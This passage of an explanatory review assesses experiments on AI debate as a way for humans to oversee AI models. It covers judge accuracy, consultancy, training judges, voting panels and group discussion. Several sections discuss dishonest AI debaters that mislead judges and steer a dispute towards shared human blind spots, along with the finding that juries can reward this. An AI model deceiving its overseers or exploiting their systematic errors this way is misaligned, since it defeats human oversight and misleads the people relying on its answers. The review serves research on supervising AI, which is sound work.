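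The 896 sessions came from only 68 people, who each judged several claims. Their accuracy also started well above 50%, so their final 70% reflects what they already knew more than the effect of debate. The seven-point gain is a better measure of that effect.

### Would it be enough to trust the model?

An ordinary assistant is usually right, so a form of supervision should also have to beat simply agreeing with it every time.

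*Confirmation bias* describes a pilot experiment in which 192 people each answered four two-choice questions about law, surgery or translation from the invented language Lojban. All of them could chat freely with GPT-3.5, and half also saw a one-turn debate, with an argument from the model for each answer. Those who saw the debate got 73% right, compared with 69% for those who had only the chat. But the model alone scored 75%, so participants would have done at least as well by accepting its answers.

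The same paper reanalyses a 2022 experiment by Bowman and colleagues, in which people who chatted with a language model outperformed both the model and people working alone. On factual questions, participants did best when they didn't talk to the model at all, and worse the longer they talked. They may have answered the questions they knew and accepted the model's answers on the rest. This would raise accuracy without catching any of the model's mistakes on questions the person can't answer, which are the ones that matter for supervision.

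In the paper's main experiment, which did not use debate, 106 freelancers checked GPT-4's answers by searching online. Half of them were also given research questions, written by the model, that were meant to help. The questions did not help overall. As they searched, both groups became more confident in the model's answers, including the wrong ones. The pilot used one-turn debate, a weak version of the procedure, and GPT-3.5, an old model, so it provides little evidence about longer debates today. But none of the larger debate experiments shows that judges would get more answers right than they would by simply agreeing with a model that is usually right.

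### Debates without a hidden text

In October 2026, Carro and colleagues published an experiment in which the debaters had no hidden text to quote from. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated 100 questions about ten developments in science and technology, including supersonic aircraft, exascale computers and images of black holes. Each debater had three turns of up to 100 words. On American aviation policy in the 1970s, for example, the honest debater argued that the United States had banned supersonic passenger flights. The dishonest debater argued that the country had only paid for exploratory research, which it gave up as unpromising.

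The honest debater pointed out that Concorde began carrying passengers in 1976. The dishonest debater replied that nobody can ban something that does not exist. A judge who remembers Concorde can settle this at once, but one who has never heard of it and has agreed not to look anything up must decide which debater to believe.

Each person judged one debate. Before the debate, they said which of two general statements they believed (for instance, that humans had or had not built reliable supersonic aircraft) and which of the two specific statements they thought was true. After it, they chose between the specific statements again. The table also includes two groups who judged debates alone before discussing them, and a group who answered a different question after the debate. The numbers of people who switched are calculated from the percentages in the paper's appendix.

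| | Judges | Right before | Right after | Wrong to right | Right to wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debate, main group | 92 | 41.3% | 57.6% | 19 | 4 |
| Debate, before discussion with people | 127 | 52.0% | 63.0% | 21 | 7 |
| Debate, before discussion with AI models | 105 | 50.5% | 54.3% | 18 | 14 |
| Consultancy | 80 | 51.3% | 48.8% | 16 | 18 |
| Debate, then a related question | 89 | 50.6% | 58.4% | 18 | 11 |

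**Debate compared with no help.** The 16-point rise in the main group is statistically significant (p = 0.028 after adjusting for the number of tests). The pattern of switching shows that the rise was more than the drift back towards 50% that tends to happen when people guess again after an unlucky start. Of the 54 judges who began with the wrong answer, 35% changed it, compared with 11% of the 38 who began with the right one. After consultancy, the figures were 41% and 44%, so consultants changed more minds, but judges were about as likely to abandon a right answer as a wrong one.

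The other two groups gained 11 and 4 points, but neither gain was significant after the same adjustment. Across all three groups, accuracy rose from 48.5% to 58.6%, so 10 points is probably a better estimate of the benefit than 16.

In the main group, 53 of 92 judges (57.6%) ended with the right answer, which on these numbers alone may not be better than chance. If they had all tossed coins, a result at least this far from half would still occur roughly one time in six. The 95% interval for their accuracy runs from about 47% to 67%. Carro and colleagues tested whether accuracy had risen, not whether it was better than guessing.

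In the larger sample of 324 judges, accuracy was 58.6%, with an interval of about 53% to 64%. That interval excludes chance, but it includes the 56–57% that lie-detection research suggests for picking the liar out of two unrelated speakers. Judges learned something from these debates, but perhaps little more than they would have from separate statements by two strangers.

The paper reports no direct test of debate against consultancy for human judges. Final scores were 57.6% for debate and 48.8% for consultancy, and a gap that large would occur by chance about a quarter of the time. The difference in how much each group's score changed is stronger evidence (p of about 0.03, not adjusted for other tests), but the consultancy group started ten points higher and so had more right answers to lose. When all 324 debate judges are included, the final gap is ten points, which would occur by chance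 about one time in nine.

That is suggestive, but a significant improvement in one group and none in another does not prove that the groups differ. The conditions were also separate experiments, and average pay was £16.93 an hour in the main debate group and £11.48 in consultancy, so the judges may have differed in effort or ability.

Judges' general beliefs made a large difference to their final accuracy. In the main group, accuracy rose from 62% to 70% among judges with a true general belief and from 20% to 44% among those with a false one. Judges with a false belief improved more, as one would expect from people with more mistakes to correct, but their accuracy was still below 50%. Each of these two subgroups had fewer than 50 judges, so neither change is statistically reliable by itself.

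### Does the benefit carry over to related questions?

Carro and colleagues tested whether a debate helps judges answer other questions on the same topic. After a debate about whether supersonic airliners existed, for example, a judge might have to say whether a crash in 2000 involved a commercial flight or a test flight. The 89 judges who answered a different question got 58.4% right, almost the same as the main group, and the researchers take this as a sign that the benefit of debate carries over to related questions.

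The evidence is weak. The interval around 58.4% runs from 49% to 67%, so these judges may have been guessing. Their accuracy on the new question could plausibly be anywhere from 13 points below the main group's to 15 points above it. Because they answered different questions before and after the debate, the rise from 50.6% doesn't measure improvement in the usual sense. Judges with a false general belief scored 31% before the debate and 48% on the new question, while those with a true one scored 73% and 71%. These scores are consistent with debate mainly correcting the false general belief, and that correction carrying over to the new question, but the groups are too small to confirm this.

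### How confident should judges be?

Consultancy made judges more confident but not more accurate. Their average confidence rose from 57 to 73 on a 100-point scale, while fewer than half ended with the right answer. In the main debate group, average confidence rose from 58 to 68. If we treat these ratings as probabilities, the consultancy judges ended up about 25 points overconfident and the debate judges about 10.

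Confident verdicts were still more reliable than hesitant ones. Among people who had read debates, 61% of all verdicts were right, but 74% were right when confidence was at least 75. Raising the cut-off to 85 improved accuracy by only one more percentage point and left just 28% of the verdicts. Khan and colleagues had found a sharper difference with the stories, where 94% of verdicts given with at least 75% confidence were right, and these made up 65% of all verdicts. Their judges were underconfident in debates, while Carro and colleagues' judges were overconfident. People seem to recognise good evidence, but are less able to tell when neither side has given them any.

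### Hidden information and untrained debaters

The table shows how many percentage points debate was ahead by in each comparison. An asterisk marks a difference that could easily be due to chance.

| | Lead over no help | Lead over consultancy | Reliably better than chance? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stories, human debaters | Not measured | 10 | Yes |
| Stories, GPT-4 debaters | Not measured | −2* | Yes |
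| Stories, GPT-4 Turbo debaters | 28 (other questions) | 10 | Yes |
| COVID-19 claims | 7 | 10 | Yes, also before the debate |
| Science and technology, 92 judges | 16 | 9* | No |
| Science and technology, all 324 judges | 10 | 10* | Yes |

In nearly every experiment, judges' accuracy was about ten percentage points higher after debate than after consultancy, but the improvement over no help varied much more. When GPT-4 Turbo models debated, judges went from 1.5 right answers per wrong answer to 7.3, about a fivefold increase. That ratio rose about 1.4-fold for the COVID-19 claims and 1.5-fold for science and technology.

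Information asymmetry is the most likely cause of the difference, though it may not explain all of it, because the judges, questions and models also varied. A judge who has not read a story knows almost nothing about it, so one verified sentence from the text can decide the question. Khan and colleagues expected debate to fail without verified quotations, because a dishonest debater could invent a rival version of the story. But hiding the text from judges is not enough for debate to help, since the judges of the detective-story debates scored close to chance.

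Carro and colleagues argue that their design is closer to real supervision because the AI models knew more than the judges in general, not just about one document. But their questions were simple factual ones. Of the experiments here, only the OpenAI debates required judges to follow difficult reasoning, and in those debates the judges often failed to catch the dishonest side.

The debaters' training also limits what we can conclude from the scores. In every experiment, researchers assigned the answers that debaters defended, and no model had been trained with rewards for persuading human judges. The closest thing to such training was choosing the best of 16 speeches. This kind of pressure to persuade seems to have helped human judges find the right answer, since they were less accurate when Khan and colleagues substituted two weaker debaters, Claude 2.1 and GPT-3.5. But developers had already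 trained all of these models to be honest and helpful, which may have put whichever copy had to lie at a disadvantage.

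## Can better judges be chosen, trained or combined?

In Carro and colleagues' 2026 experiment, ordinary people who read a debate and decided alone were right about 59% of the time. Developers who rely on human verdicts might get more accurate ones by looking for unusually good judges, training the judges they have, or asking several people to judge each debate.

### The search for superjudges

In *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, Irving and Askell hoped that researchers could find, train or assemble "superjudges". They had in mind the psychologist Philip Tetlock's Good Judgment Project, in which volunteers forecast world events. Some amateurs predicted significantly better than their peers and many professionals. These "superforecasters" stayed accurate for years, which luck cannot explain. Their skill came partly from methods others could learn, and they did better still in teams. Brief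 training in probability also improved ordinary forecasters' accuracy for a year or more.

Superjudges would need a similarly stable skill, but lie detection doesn't seem to be one. People barely differ in how well they detect lies, and the usual qualifications don't identify the few who might be better. Aamodt and Custer (2006), in *Who Can Best Catch a Liar?*, combined 108 studies of 16,537 people and found that accuracy was not significantly related to confidence, age, experience, education or gender.

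Choosing judges by how well they evaluate arguments looks more promising. When Boudreau and McCubbins set maths problems, people with higher maths scores could sometimes work out which of two experts was lying. But they may have managed this because they knew the subject, and people who seem well qualified sometimes judge worse. Students who knew a lot about politics were more biased when they rated political arguments, and judges who knew detective stories well were less accurate in the debates about them. There is also no clear case for choosing confident people. In Carro and colleagues' experiment, judges who were less confident beforehand gained about four percentage points more from a debate than the others, although this difference was not statistically significant.

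A direct test would have the same people judge many debates and check whether the best judges in one set of debates were also the best in the next. The detective-story experiment and Carro and colleagues' experiment had each person judge only one debate, so neither could distinguish skilled judges from lucky ones.

Such a test would need many debates. Suppose 10 of 100 candidates would judge 75% of debates correctly and the other 90 would judge 60% correctly. If everyone judges 20 debates and the pass mark is 15, about six of the good judges pass, along with 11 of the others. With 100 debates each and a pass mark of 70, about nine of the good judges and two of the others pass.

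The debates would also need to be about questions with known answers. Irving and Askell suggest starting with questions that the experimenters can answer, but they would prefer a filter that works without known answers. It might compare a candidate's verdicts with those of other judges, or with those of people who had more time. They also ask whether the ability to judge debates carries over from one subject to another. If it doesn't, a judge who did well on questions with known answers might do badly on the questions where developers most need human verdicts.

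### Does training raise sensitivity or suspicion?

*Does Training Improve the Detection of Deception?* (Hauch, Sporer and colleagues, 2016) combined 30 studies that compared trained people with untrained ones. On average, training improved accuracy by 0.33 standard deviations. Participants judged an average of about 20 statements each. If luck explains most of the differences between their scores, one standard deviation is about 11 percentage points, so training would raise a typical score from 54% to about 58%.

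The benefit depended on what people learned.

| Training | Studies | Gain in accuracy (standard deviations) |
|---|---|---|
| What speakers say | 7 | 0.65 |
| A mixture of methods | 9 | 0.34 |
| How speakers look and sound | 10 | 0.28 |
| Feedback on whether each verdict was right | 4 | 0.19 |

The most successful programmes taught people to look for signs that a speaker is remembering a real event, such as sensory detail, spontaneous corrections and admissions of forgetting. These programmes raised accuracy by about seven percentage points, by the same rough conversion. Feedback alone did little, and most of its average effect came from a single study. Hauch and colleagues suggest that people who learn only whether they were right don't find out which signs they should have used.

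The weak results for behaviour fit Hartwig and Bond's view that lie detection is difficult, even for people who know what to look for, because liars give few signs. Jordan, Brimbal and colleagues, in *A test of the micro-expressions training tool*, taught people to recognise fleeting facial expressions that supposedly reveal hidden emotions. The training did not improve lie detection in their experiment with 90 people. *The Eyes Don't Have It* tested the popular claim that liars tend to look up and to their right. People who learned about this supposed sign averaged 16.3 correct verdicts out of 32, compared with 16.6 for those who didn't and the 16 expected from guessing.

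Training could also raise accuracy on lies just by making people more suspicious, but that would lower their accuracy on truths. Eleven of the studies that Hauch and colleagues combined reported accuracy on lies and truths separately. In those studies, training raised accuracy on lies by 0.42 standard deviations and left accuracy on truths almost unchanged (0.06), so people seem to have become better on average at telling lies from truths.

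Training probably shifted bias too. Programmes that taught signs of lying improved accuracy on lies by 0.55 standard deviations but did not improve accuracy on truths. Programmes that taught signs of honesty improved accuracy on truths the most, by 0.78 standard deviations. Hauch and colleagues could not measure the shift in bias because most studies reported too little data, but they describe a 2009 experiment in which Masip and colleagues taught people worthless signs. People called more statements lies after learning false signs of lying, and more statements honest after learning false signs of honesty.

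The true benefit of training may be smaller than the average suggests, because published studies found larger gains than unpublished ones (0.37 against 0.20). The best programmes would also be hard to adapt to AI debate, because a debater arguing about why a bridge closed isn't remembering the closure, and an AI system can add vivid detail or a spontaneous correction to any answer. The findings on how to teach may be more useful. Sessions of 20 minutes or less had no measurable effect, and neither did lectures or videos without written instructions.

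### Aids for judging arguments

Debate judges need more help evaluating arguments than spotting signs of lying. Irving and Askell suggest practice, peer review, training against biases, and argument mapping, in which people draw an argument as a diagram of claims and reasons. They leave open which of these would work.

Experiments on jurors and readers suggest that an aid to judgement should be specific. Jones and Kovera's visual demonstration made jurors more sensitive to the quality of a study, whereas opposing experts without one had only made them more sceptical. When Cruz and Lombrozo's readers tried to write their own explanation, they noticed gaps that jargon had hidden. In Salerno and colleagues' mock trials, individuals judged more accurately when something led them to focus on the experts' research.

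A checklist for debate judges could apply these findings by having judges identify the claim their verdict depends on, then explain in their own words why that claim is true or false. Asking judges for both sides' arguments would be safer than asking them to defend their current view, since Little and Nunnari's participants came to favour the side they had to argue for.

Advice about what kind of evidence to trust is riskier. A checklist that directed judges to the physical evidence would probably have helped them with one of the detective stories but might have hurt them with another. Researchers therefore need to test a checklist on several kinds of case, with both sound and unsound arguments, or they could mistake extra doubt for better judgement.

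### The arithmetic of voting

Developers could also accept that individual judges are mediocre and have several of them vote. The French mathematician Condorcet showed in the eighteenth century when this should work. Suppose a question has two possible answers, each judge is right with probability p, and their mistakes are unrelated. In a panel of three, the majority is right if all three are right (p³) or exactly two are (3p²(1 − p)). The total is 3p² − 2p³, or about 65% when p is 60%.

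| Number of judges | Majority right if each judge is right 60% of the time | Majority right if each judge is right 45% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 45% |
| 3 | 65% | 43% |
| 11 | 75% | 37% |
| 101 | 98% | 16% |

Under Condorcet's jury theorem, the majority of a large enough group of judges is almost certain to be right if each judge's chance of being right is above one half, and almost certain to be wrong if it is below. Real judges differ in ability, but according to *Can individual subjective confidence in training questions predict group performance*, majority voting is still likely to help when people are right more than half the time on average and different people make different mistakes.

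Pooling judgements also avoids having to identify the best judge in advance. In *Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol*, people estimated quantities relevant to managing natural resources. No personal characteristic or type of expertise clearly predicted who would do well. But most of the eight randomly formed groups, each with five to nine members, were at least as accurate as the median individual. Accuracy also varied less between groups than between individuals.

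### Does it help to talk?

When most judges in a group are wrong, a majority vote will be wrong too, but discussion can correct the mistake. *The potential for effective reasoning guides children's preference for small group discussion* explains that one person may persuade a mistaken majority if the right answer can be demonstrated.

Discussion also seems to help a little with detecting lies, although lies are much harder to prove. Klein and Epley (2015) ran four experiments, each with 180 to 360 people. In the first two, according to Quartz's *Research shows how you can tell if someone is lying*, individuals and groups of three judged whether speakers in ten videos were telling the truth. The third used *Golden Balls*, a British television show in which contestants try to work out who is lying, with up to £100,000 at stake. Groups caught up to 62% of lies and individuals up to 54%, according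 to Scientific American's *Lie Detection Is a Team Sport*.

Groups caught eight percentage points more lies than individuals did, but were no better at recognising truths. If half of the statements are lies, this raises overall accuracy by four points, about as much as the average training programme does. Klein and Epley found that the advantage came from the discussion itself, not from combining separate opinions or from a change in truth bias.

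Hamlin, Bolger and colleagues (2021) found a similar result with written statements, which are closer to a debate transcript. In *Structured groups make more accurate veracity judgements than individuals*, they tested 250 people, and groups that followed a structured procedure were more accurate than individuals. Larger groups may not do much better, since the research summarised in *Detecting ulterior motives from verbal cues in group deliberations* found no significant effect of group size on lie detection.

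In *Thinking together*, participants judged whether news stories were fake more accurately after a brief discussion in a small group than after extra time to think alone. This suggests that discussion helps not only because people spend longer on the question. Carro and colleagues cite an experiment by Navajas and colleagues (2018) in which one minute of discussion in small groups improved collective accuracy on other questions. According to that study's title, combining the answers from a small number of debates "outperforms the wisdom of large crowds".

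However, *Student progress decision-making in programmatic assessment* warns that group members can influence one another's estimates during discussion and reach a consensus that is no more accurate, while believing that it is.

### Panels that judged AI debates

Carro and colleagues tested both voting and discussion with people who had read AI debates. For voting, they sorted 216 judges into 72 panels of three after the experiment, grouping people who had read the same debate. Each judge had given a verdict before any discussion, and the panel's verdict was the one most of its members had chosen. The researchers also tried weighted voting, in which more confident judges' votes counted for more.

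| | Panels right before the debate | Panels right after the debate |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 31 of 72 (43.1%) | 45 of 72 (62.5%) |
| Vote weighted by confidence | 33 of 72 (45.8%) | 47 of 72 (65.3%) |

Both increases are statistically significant (p = 0.028 after adjusting for the number of tests). But both columns describe panels, so the increases measure the effect of reading a debate. The benefit of voting is the difference between panels and individual judges after the debate, which is small. Majority votes were right 62.5% of the time, and individual judges about 59–61%, depending on which groups are included. With only 72 panels, the 95% interval around 62.5% runs from about 51% to 73%, so the panels may have been no better than individual judges, or considerably better.

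The 19-point increase also overstates how much the debate improved individual judgment. After the debate, 20% of the judges in these panels switched to the right answer and 7% switched away from it, a net gain of 13 points. When judges are right about half the time, Condorcet's formula predicts that each extra point of individual accuracy adds about 1.5 points to the accuracy of a three-judge panel. A 13-point individual gain would therefore raise the panel's accuracy by about 19.5 points, almost exactly the increase observed.

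There is little sign that weighting votes by confidence helped. After the debate, it gave the right answer in two more panels than a simple majority did, but it had the same two-panel lead before anyone read the debate. The AI Security Institute's question about giving confident people's verdicts more weight therefore remains open.

To test discussion, Carro and colleagues had 127 judges give individual verdicts and then chat online in small groups. A coordinator encouraged everyone to take part and ended the conversation after three to ten minutes. Accuracy barely changed, from 63.0% to 62.2%, but average confidence rose from 66 to 71 on a 100-point scale. Another 105 judges each discussed the debate with two AI models, which argued for opposite answers. Their accuracy rose from 54.3% to 57.1%, which could easily be due to chance, and their confidence rose from 71 to 76.

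Discussion nearly tripled the success rate on the Linda puzzle, where one person could prove the answer to the rest. The debate judges usually had no such proof. Group members had all read the same debate and agreed not to look anything up, so they had little new information to share unless someone already knew the subject. Of the 127 judges in the human groups, six switched to the right answer during the discussion and seven switched to the wrong one.

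### Mistakes that jurors share

Condorcet's calculation assumes that judges' mistakes are unrelated, but people often find the same false argument convincing. UK AISI's *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* notes that both AISI's outline of a safety case for debate and Anthropic's research agenda identify systematic human error as a weak point. In *What Happens When They're Smarter Than Us?*, Voudouris (2026) argues that debaters can steer a dispute towards a judge's blind spots, and proposes "debate-by-jury", in which several people judge each debate, as a partial remedy. Juries help when jurors' errors are relatively unrelated, but voting can make errors worse when jurors share a bias.

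A jury can be more accurate than a single judge overall but easier to mislead on some questions. Suppose that judges are right 65% of the time on nine-tenths of questions, but only 30% of the time on the remaining tenth, which involve a common misconception. A single judge is right 61.5% of the time overall. A majority of 11 judges is right 85% of the time on the ordinary questions but only 8% of the time on the others, which gives 77% overall. A dishonest debater who can steer the dispute to the common misconception therefore wins 92% of the time against the jury, compared with 70% against a single judge.

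Training on many separate verdicts already averages out some random mistakes, even if one person judges each debate. Neither this averaging nor averaging across a jury removes mistakes that judges share, and a jury would more consistently reward the system for exploiting them.

Carro and colleagues' results show how much a panel's shared beliefs can affect its accuracy. In 36 of the 72 panels, most members began with a false general belief about the topic. Reading the debate raised the accuracy of these panels' majority votes from 19% to 42%, so most were still wrong. Panels in which most members began with a true belief improved from 67% to 83%.

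Jurors who think differently from one another may be less likely to make the same mistakes. In one study in *Enhancing the Wisdom of the Crowd With Cognitive-Process Diversity*, people estimated quantities either intuitively or analytically. The average of 30 analytical estimates had a mean error of 27.2, compared with 24.8 for the average of just one analytical and one intuitive estimate, although the uncertainty around both figures is large. The benefit may be smaller in a debate, because a wrong verdict can only be outvoted, while an estimate that is too high can be offset by one that is too low.

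Carro and colleagues also gave AI judges true or false beliefs and had them discuss debates in panels of seven. When all seven were copies of one model, accuracy fell from 50.9% to 48.1% during the discussion, which may be due to chance. When the panel combined several models that had been given different personal backgrounds, accuracy rose from 58.3% to 64.3%. The experiment can't show whether the mix of models or the backgrounds made the difference, and people may not behave like either kind of panel.

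Superjudges are harder to select because a jury also needs variety. If developers choose people whose verdicts match those of other judges, one of the filters Irving and Askell suggest, they may end up with jurors who share the same blind spots. People who are right when most others are wrong would be more useful, but to find them, developers need debates whose answers they already know.
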